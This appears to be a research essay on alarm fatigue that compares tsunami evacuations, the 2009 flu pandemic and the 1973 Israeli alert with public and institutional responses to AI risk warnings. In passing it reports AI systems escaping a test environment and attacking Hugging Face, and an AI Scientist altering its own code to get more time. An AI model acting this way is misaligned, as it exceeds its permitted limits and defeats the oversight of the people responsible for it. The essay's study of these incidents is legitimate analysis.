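On 30 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula set off warnings around the Pacific. Chile responded with "perhaps the most massive evacuation ever carried out" there (quoted in DW, 2025), and the waves that arrived were about 60 centimetres high. Waves of up to three metres were expected in the Galápagos Islands, but the swell was just over one metre.

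After the earthquake off Kamchatka on 30 July 2025, Japan issued a tsunami advisory at 8:37 in the morning and raised it to a warning an hour later. The highest wave in the preliminary figures was 1.4 metres, at Kuji, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025). Some of the harm came from the evacuation. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) reports that a woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground, ten people in Hokkaido were hurt while evacuating, and eleven others suffered heat exhaustion.

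Hardly anyone in Japan had felt the earthquake, so people had to rely on what officials told them. *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) surveyed 283 residents of Shingu, a coastal city in western Japan. It found that official alerts and orders had prompted 81% of the evacuees to leave. This reliance on officials made the event more like an AI warning than the 2011 disaster was.

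Most people near the coast did not evacuate. *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, by Ohtomo and Kimura, reports a survey of 1,155 adults who had been within four kilometres of the sea. During the warning, 17% went to a shelter or another place, 41% deliberately stayed where they were, and 41% did nothing. Many of those who did nothing thought it would probably be fine this time. During the earlier, milder advisory, 23% had evacuated, so raising the alert level did not visibly lead more people to evacuate.

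Miyagi Prefecture's *津波避難行動と防災意識に関するアンケート調査結果* (2025) suggests a more innocent explanation. Of 4,183 users of a local app, 78% believed a tsunami would come but only 26% evacuated. The most common reason for staying, given by 62%, was that the evacuation order did not cover them, so for many who stayed the warning was a non-actionable alarm.

In Kushiro, on Hokkaido, residents did more than officials had asked. *Resident Evacuation and Municipal Response Following the Issuance of a Tsunami Warning* (Kawamura, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that they had fled far beyond the zones identified as at risk, and that the city needed more shelters than it had planned for.

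As in 2010, many people went home too soon. *避難行動の実態* (佐藤, 成田 and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly counts from 28 shelters in Iwaki, a city in Fukushima. The number of people inside fell sharply after midday, while the warning was still in force and hours before the largest wave came at about 6:45 in the evening. The day was very hot, and the shelters had no air conditioning. Most people who stayed in their cars outside, where they could presumably cool down, remained until five.

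### Is compliance falling?

On 20 April 2026, an earthquake off Iwate led to a warning of waves up to three metres, but no high wave followed. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年４月20日に発生した岩手県三陸沖を震源とする地震に関する住民調査について* (2026) covers 464 people who said they had been inside a mapped flood zone. Only 26% of them evacuated, though the share was 40% among those who had received an evacuation order.

| Event | Highest alert | People surveyed | Said they evacuated |
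|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Major warning | Residents told to evacuate in Iwate | 61% |
| March 2011 | Major warning | Survivors from 27 towns and cities | 79% |
| July 2025 | Warning | Adults within 4 km of the sea | 17% |
| July 2025 | Warning | App users in coastal Miyagi | 26% |
| April 2026 | Warning | People in mapped flood zones | 26% |

The figures in this table come from situations too different to show whether compliance fell. The two high figures come from major warnings and the low ones from ordinary warnings. The 2011 earthquake also shook people for minutes, and many people in the 2025 surveys were outside the danger zone. A fair test would require asking the same question in the same places after similar alerts.

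The attitudes reported in the 2026 survey are more useful. About nine in ten people were glad there had been no serious damage, and 76% accepted that the lack of a high wave couldn't be helped. Two-thirds thought they should evacuate next time. However, 34% agreed that they did not want to evacuate because the waves are only ever tens of centimetres high and do little damage. Only 20% agreed when asked whether they would rather not evacuate at the next warning, with no mention of small waves. Perhaps a fifth to a third of people in flood zones therefore have the attitude that forecasters fear, though some of them may still evacuate when warned.

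Of the people who stayed in April 2026, 37% said the forecast height was low and 23% said the alert was only a warning, not a major one. The forecast was for waves of up to three metres, which can kill, so the first group took a serious risk. The second group had learned to wait for a major warning, which is reasonable only if the agency always issues one in time.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

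During a pandemic, people have months to decide whether the warning was exaggerated. In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, a pandemic. Governments ordered vaccines in bulk, but the illness was mild for most people. By January 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, was accusing drug companies of pushing the WHO to raise a false alarm. The assembly later criticised the WHO for causing unjustified fear and wasting public money.

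The WHO's declaration was correct by its own scale, which measured how far a virus had spread and not how many people it killed. Its director-general had said in June that she expected moderate severity. But most people take "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe. An outside committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American health-policy expert, reported in 2011 that it had found no sign of commercial influence on the decision. It faulted the WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

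The 2009 flu pandemic also did more harm than it seemed to. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had died. That toll is comparable to that of ordinary seasonal flu, although far more of the victims were under 65.

France is the most plausible case of the dispute weakening a country's response to COVID-19. Its government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009, fewer than one in ten people took it, and the health minister was mocked for years for overreacting. The state's stock of surgical masks then fell from about a billion to little more than 100 million by early 2020. Officials who remembered the mockery had a reason not to spend money on masks. But budget cuts, expiry dates and a decision to make employers buy their own masks would also explain the decline, and it is hard to show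 that the stock would have lasted if the 2009 pandemic had been worse.

For other countries the evidence is weaker still. Many governments responded slowly in early 2020, but uncertainty about the virus and fear of economic damage could also explain that. A convincing study would have to show that places with a stronger backlash in 2010 did worse in 2020 because of it. Until someone shows this, we can only reasonably suspect that the 2009 warning led to more deaths in 2020.

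By contrast, a small outbreak helped South Korea prepare for a pandemic. In 2015, MERS, a coronavirus that usually spreads from camels, killed fewer than 40 people there. Tests were slow to reach hospitals, and the government was heavily criticized. It changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and the country used this power within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases. The MERS outbreak had exposed a specific failure that the government could fix.

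### When a small event helps

Small tsunamis can also prepare people. In the Iwate survey of 2010, about a quarter of those who had evacuated said they would leave immediately after the next earthquake off their coast, roughly twice the share among those who had stayed. Cautious people would give this answer whether or not they had evacuated before, so the survey can't show that evacuating made them more cautious. Similarly, in the Cabinet Office's 2012 survey, people who knew of past tsunamis and their lessons had started and finished evacuating sooner in 2011.

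A real alert also tests things that a drill cannot. 佐藤 and colleagues studied video of a beach in western Japan during the July 2025 advisory. Lifeguards made announcements and waved warning flags, and everyone in the swimming area left the water within three minutes. A tsunami from a large local earthquake could arrive that soon. The video also showed people stopping to pack up tents and take showers, so lifeguards can now tell people to leave their things behind.

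But people can practise the wrong response. 佐藤 and colleagues worry that drivers who sat in traffic jams in July 2025 and came to no harm may drive again when the next tsunami is minutes away. Going home after a low first wave is another habit that has been safe so far but could be dangerous if a later wave is higher.

A small tsunami is most likely to serve as a rehearsal when people act on the warning, find out what went wrong and can fix it. It is more likely to dull their response to later warnings when they stay put and nothing happens, or when they credit the small damage to a safeguard that the event never really tested. The effect also depends heavily on whether anyone explains why the wave was small, since a 20-centimetre wave can mean that the danger was slight or that the largest wave is still hours away.

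A moderate AI incident could therefore have opposite effects on different people. Engineers who had to shut down runaway agents would gain practice and might learn that the shutdown took too long, though an organization can also misread a near miss as proof that its safeguards work. People who only read about the incident in the news would get no such practice, much like those who stayed at home in February 2010. They would also be the most likely to judge the whole danger by an early report of limited damage.

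## Measuring whether attention to AI risk has fallen

Most people only ever read about AI incidents, and researchers can measure their response in several ways. *Concern* is how worried people tell pollsters they are. *Attention* is how much they read, search for and share, which researchers estimate from news volume, search data and post views. *Action* is what people do about the risk, such as writing to a legislator or, for legislators, proposing or voting for a bill.

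Attention to a risk can fall even when concern about it does not. Studies cited in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* found that people discussed climate change less online during the COVID-19 pandemic, but UK residents surveyed by Evensen and colleagues still considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

### What fatigue would look like

If alarm fatigue has set in, an AI incident should now produce a smaller response than an equally severe one did a few years ago, with a smaller rise in concern, fewer news articles, fewer letters to legislators, and fewer proposed bills.

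A test for falling attention has to compare incidents of equal severity. If one incident drew 100 newspaper articles in 2023 and another, twice as severe, drew 150 in 2026, coverage rose by half but fell by a quarter relative to severity. Total coverage can therefore rise despite fatigue, or fall only because recent incidents were milder.

There is no agreed severity scale for AI incidents, and the public databases are a poor substitute. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a database only if someone detects it, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and reports it. Dramatic and novel incidents in fashionable fields are the most likely to be included. This bias could conceal fatigue, because if journalists grew bored of chatbots giving dangerous advice, those incidents would stop entering the database and the remaining ones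 would still look well covered.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the crowdsourced AI Incident Database as of October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per incident. The paper proposes a model that uses Google search data to distinguish a real rise in harm from a burst of reporting. Researchers could use similar data to check whether attention per incident is falling, but they would first need people to grade each incident's severity without seeing how much coverage it got.

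### Concern rose and then levelled off

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat the same question. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

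| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new and the two open letters appeared. Concern has stayed near 50% since. Among people over 30, most of the rise came in those first two years, while adults under 30 have kept growing more worried.

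The 50–64 age group is the best candidate for fatigue in this table, since its share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Part of that fall happened because people in their late forties, who were less worried, aged into the group. But if they kept their earlier views, this would account for only about two of the twelve points.

Politics may explain some of the rest. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the gap had closed by 2025. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned in the 2026 survey. Supporters of both parties have lived through the same years of AI warnings, so fatigue alone would not make Democrats the more concerned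 group. Republicans may have become less concerned because their party now governs and favours rapid AI development.

A flat trend is also ambiguous. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer after a worse incident, even if it made them more worried. The question also doesn't mention catastrophe, and many people may have been thinking of jobs. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

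In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might wipe out humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals evidently did not tire of extinction warnings over those three years, and the level of worry among conservatives hardly changed.

YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its online panel, and Roser leaves out all such polls because they can be badly biased. In one he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. If the bias stays roughly constant, it should distort a trend less than it distorts any single figure, so the 19-point rise among liberals still deserves some weight.

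In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the question for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the figure was 53%. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic became world news, but neither event visibly changed what people expected AI to do to their own lives.

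### Recent polls with no earlier figure

Other polls report opinion at only one point in time. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the newest survey in Roser's comparison, which Ipsos conducted from 9 to 13 October, 17% considered AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

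After years of warnings, these levels of worry are high. But nobody can tell from them whether people would be more or less worried if they had heard fewer warnings.

Polls taken days apart can also give different impressions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from 16 to 18 September, found that views did not closely follow party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll that began on the 18th, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The questions were different, so both results may be right, but anyone comparing them could wrongly conclude that opinion had changed.

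Chapman University's annual survey of American fears shows how easily a change in survey questions can be mistaken for a change in concern. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. In April 2026, 51.9% of respondents were afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked that fear third. But 2026 was the first year the survey included specific questions about AI, so AI could not have made the list before.

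High concern also does not mean that people put AI first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. People can truthfully tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still rarely think about it.

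### Searches and resignations

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. If they are right, extinction warnings would have failed from the start rather than through fatigue, which requires a stronger early response that later faded. The search data contain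 no such response.

Ten months after their paper, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction spread very widely. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had trained models at OpenAI and then spent four months at Anthropic. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents his resignation post alongside two earlier ones.

| Researcher | Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
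| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Views fell by more than 80% from Leike to Sharma, a drop that on its own could have looked like a clear case of alarm fatigue. Seven months later, views rose about a hundredfold. This pattern fits neither steady fatigue nor steady growth.

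The comparison is rough. X counts how often it displays a post, so 100 million views could come from far fewer people. Leike's total may have built up over two years, while Sharma's covers two days. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike criticised one company's priorities, whereas Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The comparison also includes only resignations that journalists remembered, and adding the unnoticed ones might reveal a decline that these three cases cannot show.

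The Hugging Face attack may have renewed attention to AI risk, as the fatigue theory allows, because a strong new stimulus restores a habituated response. But if the theory can explain both a fall in attention and a later rise, its defenders need to specify in advance which events will count as strong.

### Why did Coxon's warning spread?

Seniority cannot be the reason, because the departures of two senior researchers did not have a comparable effect. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel prize, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over safety.

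Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger at data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. When Leike resigned in May 2024, hardly anyone tracked opposition to them. Around February and March 2026, several pollsters found that opinion had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having a data centre nearby. The timing fits, since Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon after it had turned. But many other things changed in the seven months between their resignations. Resenting an electricity bill is also very different from fearing extinction, though it may make people more willing to believe the worst of the companies responsible.

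The July incidents may also have helped Coxon's post spread. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Washington as already rattled by the attack on Hugging Face when Coxon posted. If the attack did help the post spread, a moderate incident made people more receptive to the next warning. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted the opposite, that people would shrug off an AI system's next, slightly more determined escape.

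Support from Coxon's colleagues may also have helped his post spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon. Most readers can't check a claim about what happens inside an AI company, so agreement from people who still work there is some of the best evidence they can get. But Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading, in which case his support was partly a result of its reach.

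A letter from July 2026 tests all three explanations. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By then the public had turned against data centres, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, and the signatories far outnumbered the colleagues who endorsed Coxon. Yet by Lichtenberg's account, the letter drew no political response as quick or as bipartisan as the one in September. These conditions were therefore not enough, even together. Coxon's post, by contrast, told a simple story about one person who had quit, and it said bluntly that people could die. He had also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made him harder to dismiss as a salesman.

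Chance is another possibility. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, which leads more of them to repeat it. A related process, the *information cascade*, can start even among sensible people. Suppose each reader has a private hunch about whether a warning is correct, each hunch has a two-in-three chance of being right, and readers can see what earlier readers decided. If the first two endorse the warning, a third reader who privately doubts it has two hunches in favour and one against, and endorses it too. Every later reader is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements may contain no more information than the first two.

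Cascades can amplify true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the reaction is no evidence for or against what Coxon said. They also often start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour. If his warning spread this way, an equally good one might have gone unnoticed, and the difference between Sharma's reach and his would be weak evidence of how tired the public was of warnings.

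A cascade of belief should also have changed poll results. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good barely changed, so the episode looks more like a cascade of attention. But that question was about daily life, and the poll's question about human survival has no earlier figure for comparison. Anger about data centres, the July incidents and support from Coxon's colleagues probably all made his post easier to believe and share, but one large success isn't enough to show how much each contributed or how much was luck.

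Some politicians also responded. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". These reactions are weaker evidence than a vote would be, because politicians risk little by talking to reporters, especially two months before an election.

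### What was left by November

On 13 November Coxon posted about a chart that he attributed to Anthropic's presentation to investors. The post passed one million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). That was about as many as Sharma had drawn, but more than 99% fewer than the 142 million Axios had reported for Coxon's September post.

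This post was more technical and described how quickly Anthropic was reducing the computing power it needed to train a model. The chart had no numbers on its vertical axis, and other researchers argued about whether it meant anything. Omar Khattab of MIT thought it had no content, while a former Anthropic employee said people should take it seriously. In September, Coxon had made a claim that anyone could understand, and his colleagues had publicly agreed with him.

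Journalists were still covering him, but partly for other reasons. At Stanford on 9 November, a professor asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares, which he called blood money. His answer became the headline of NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. On 19 November he spoke to the news agency AFP outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that can build its own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carried the interview, reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading that day after the largest stock-market listing ever.

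So attention had fallen a long way by late November, though it had not disappeared. Fatigue may not be the cause. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* in which the public suddenly discovers a problem, gets excited about solving it, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. This decline can follow the first alarm about a problem, so it doesn't require repeated warnings. Downs also thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would usually get more attention afterwards than it did before. The decline would point to fatigue only if the next warning as blunt and well supported as Coxon's got a weaker response than his did.

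### Do AI worries compete with each other?

Ball and other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. This is a version of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, in which worry about one AI risk leaves less for others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, *affect generalisation*, in which worry about one danger increases worry about others.

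Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a single style so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

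The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

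The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as support for a general rule that one AI worry seldom displaces another. The experiments are good evidence for that within a single sitting, but they measured individual opinions, so they cannot show whether extinction warnings take newspaper space or research funding away from other AI problems.

The experiments also give less direct evidence about fatigue. Participants had already lived through the open letters and a year of news about them, and five more headlines still changed their minds a little, so they were not completely jaded. But nobody had run the same experiment in 2022, so the effect may once have been larger. Each person also saw the headlines only once, so the study did not test what happens to people who read such headlines every week for a year.

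### Has anyone tested repeated AI warnings?

No published experiment appears to have exposed people to many warnings of AI catastrophe and then measured their response to a new one, and the closest studies each lack something important.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warned people about risks such as manipulative language and loss of privacy while they used a chatbot. In a two-week study, 44 of 45 participants said it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their concern about each risk did not change significantly. The repeated warnings apparently helped people notice specific problems without making them more worried in general. However, the group was small, the dangers were minor, and the results were self-reported.

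*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. This could be because of fatigue, but it could equally be because they had already heard the arguments and adjusted their estimates. People who arrived with high estimates also had less room to raise them.

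A better experiment would randomly divide people into four groups for six months:

1. weekly warnings about AI catastrophe;
2. weekly reports of real AI incidents that did little harm;
3. weekly warnings for three months, followed by three months without any;
4. weekly AI news that contains no warnings.

Everyone would then receive the same new, serious warning. The researchers would record who opened it, how likely people thought a catastrophe was before and after reading it, and who used an attached link to write to their representative. Comparing the first group with the fourth would test for fatigue. The second group's results would show whether minor incidents dull the response, and the third group's would show whether a quiet period restores it.

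Researchers would have to separate fatigue from forgetting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation meant to change their minds, and found that most of the effect had worn off. Concern could therefore fall between warnings even if people would respond just as strongly to the next one, so the important measurement is the response to the final warning.

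They would also have to avoid the ambiguity in the Harvard result. If the first group reacted less to the final warning than the fourth but ended up at least as worried and as willing to write, its members had probably been persuaded earlier. The weaker reaction would be fatigue if they also ended up less worried or less willing to write.

Small variations could identify the cause. Half of each group could receive the final warning in an unfamiliar format, which should help if the problem is habituation. Half could also read an honest account of how the warner's earlier predictions turned out, which should make more difference if the problem is disbelief.

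The study would have to be large. If 20% of the fourth group wrote to their representative and fatigue reduced this to 16% in the first, each group would need about 1,450 people to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The final warning would also have to be real, because frightening thousands of people with an invented disaster would be wrong and could damage trust in genuine warnings. The researchers might have to keep sending weekly messages until a suitable warning came along. Since Americans have already heard years of AI warnings, it would be worth repeating the study in a country where the press has covered such warnings much less.

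## Would the people who must act respond to a critical AI warning?

In an emergency, the response would depend more on a few people than on the public. If a developer's monitors showed a model breaking into outside computers, an engineer would have to see the warning and someone would have to shut the model down, perhaps before any journalist heard about it. We can learn little about how these people would react from polls or view counts on posts.

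Four things have to go right. Someone must notice the warning, believe it, have the authority to act on it (or reach someone who does), and act in time. The chance of an adequate response is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(response) = P(notice) × P(believe) × P(authority) × P(in time)

If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of a response is only 41%. If one has a 20% chance, the chance of a response cannot exceed 20%, whatever the other three are. A second route to someone with authority would raise the 41% to about 65% if the two routes were independent, but they aren't if both run through the same on-call engineer.

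Alarm fatigue mostly affects whether people notice and believe warnings, though it can also make them slower to act. It can't explain a case in which people noticed a danger and believed in it but had no power to stop it, and fewer warnings would not have helped them. So one way to test the concern about fatigue is to find out whether people failed to notice the danger, believe in it or act on it.

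### The Lemoine effect, premise by premise

The most explicit argument that early alarms spoil later ones is the Lemoine effect. As Yudkowsky and Soares state it on If Anyone Builds It, it has three premises:

1. The most easily alarmed person raises each AI alarm first, and too early.
2. Other people correctly dismiss the alarm, because current technology does not justify it.
3. The dismissal teaches society not to take the concern seriously, so it is hard to raise again once the technology has improved.

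The first premise is nearly true by definition. When thousands of people are watching for a danger, the first to warn of it will usually be whoever needs the least evidence, and the more people are watching, the earlier the first warning will come. But this applies only to dangers that somebody foresaw. The first warning given is also not always the first one people hear. Many newspaper readers probably learned that AI agents could attack a company autonomously only after some had done it.

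The second premise is true of claims about the present. Yudkowsky and Soares list warning signs they think the world ignored, including a Bing chatbot that wrote about engineering deadly viruses and Sakana's "AI Scientist", which tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They agree that none of these systems could do serious harm, and that nobody knows whether the systems meant anything by it or were acting out a role. People who concluded that those models were harmless were right, but they had no grounds to conclude the same about later models. To keep these two judgments separate, a developer that dismisses an alarm could write down what would make it look again.

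The argument depends most on the third premise, and Lemoine's case does not support it well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and that OpenAI told ChatGPT in April 2025 not to make confident claims about it. They see this as suppressing the claim without investigating it. But treating the question as open is much more generous than Google's flat rejection in 2022. Also in April 2025, less than three years after people ridiculed Lemoine, Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, which includes the question of whether AI systems might be conscious.

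Attempts by AI systems to escape are a more important test. Contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was news around the world. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that others in the industry pressed OpenAI for an explanation within days, and that the company called the incident unprecedented. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that hacking another company goes far beyond the slightly more determined attempt they had in mind. But that also means a serious enough incident can overcome years of earlier dismissals, as a critical warning would have to.

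Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called OpenAI's disclosure a PR announcement first and an apology second, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He was objecting to the company's motives, which is not a sign of alarm fatigue. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, who often serves as the company's unofficial voice, seemed spooked.

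The Lemoine effect would threaten a critical warning only if it also spread from one dismissed claim to all later ones. Evidence from magpies and hospital staff suggests that it need not spread when listeners can tell the signals apart. An engineer knows that a chatbot claiming to have feelings is different from an agent breaking into a server, and has no reason to doubt a report of the second because the first was dismissed. A reader who thinks of both as "AI scares" might well do so. The effect is therefore least likely to spread among the people whose response matters most in the first hours.

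People can get used to ignoring warnings even when none of them are false alarms. Science fiction taught people to expect a bright red line, such as a machine that demands its freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems cross "a dull reddish-brown line" first, that companies and governments get used to ignoring it, and that the line then gradually turns redder. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger and called it the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but people there came to accept it as normal because the shuttles had returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed and the crew died. The danger signs were real every time, so better warnings about the seals might not have helped unless someone had decided in advance how much damage was too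 much.

### Israel's alert of May 1973

Israel went on a costly military alert a few months before Egypt attacked it in 1973. That spring, Israel had received reports that Egypt would go to war in May. Some came from Ashraf Marwan, who was close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure and ordered an alert known as Blue-White, which lasted until August without an attack. Published estimates of its cost range from about $10 million to several times that.

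The warning signs returned in the autumn. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, that Syria's army was in position to attack. On 1 October Egypt began what it called an exercise along the Suez Canal. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two reports suggesting the exercise could be cover for a war, but his superior did not pass them on. A few days later the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira still considered war unlikely. Elazar put the standing army on high alert on 5 October, but most of Israel's soldiers were reservists and stayed at home.

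That night Marwan told the head of the Mossad that the war would start the next day. In the morning, Elazar and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, argued over how many reservists to mobilise, and Meir approved a large call-up at about nine. Israel's leaders expected the attack at about six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Historians disagree about how much the May alert mattered. In 1977, Michael Handel treated the cry-wolf effect as one of the causes of the surprise. Sadat claimed in his memoirs that Dayan had blamed two earlier mobilisations, which cost ten million dollars each, for his reluctance to order a third. Sadat's claim is weaker evidence because it is second-hand and he was the enemy leader who had planned the surprise.

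In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Uri Bar-Joseph puts most of the blame on Zeira and a few other intelligence officers. They held to a theory that Egypt would not attack until it could strike Israel's air bases, and they explained away the signs that did not fit. He also argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices inside Egypt were switched on when they were not. Elazar and Dayan had the authority to mobilise, but they would have taken silence from those devices as reassurance. On this account, the response might have failed even without the alert in May.

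It isn't certain that the May alert was a false alarm. Sadat wrote that he never meant to attack then and was only trying to deceive Israel. According to other accounts, he planned a war for May and postponed it. If he postponed it partly because of Israel's preparations, the alert belongs under "averted by the response".

The alert probably mattered, partly by changing whom people trusted. Elazar had been worried in May and Zeira had not, and events seemed to prove Zeira right, so Elazar had a good reason to defer to him in October. Marwan had also been wrong about May, but it was still his clear warning in October that got the government to call up the reserves, although the warning came too late.

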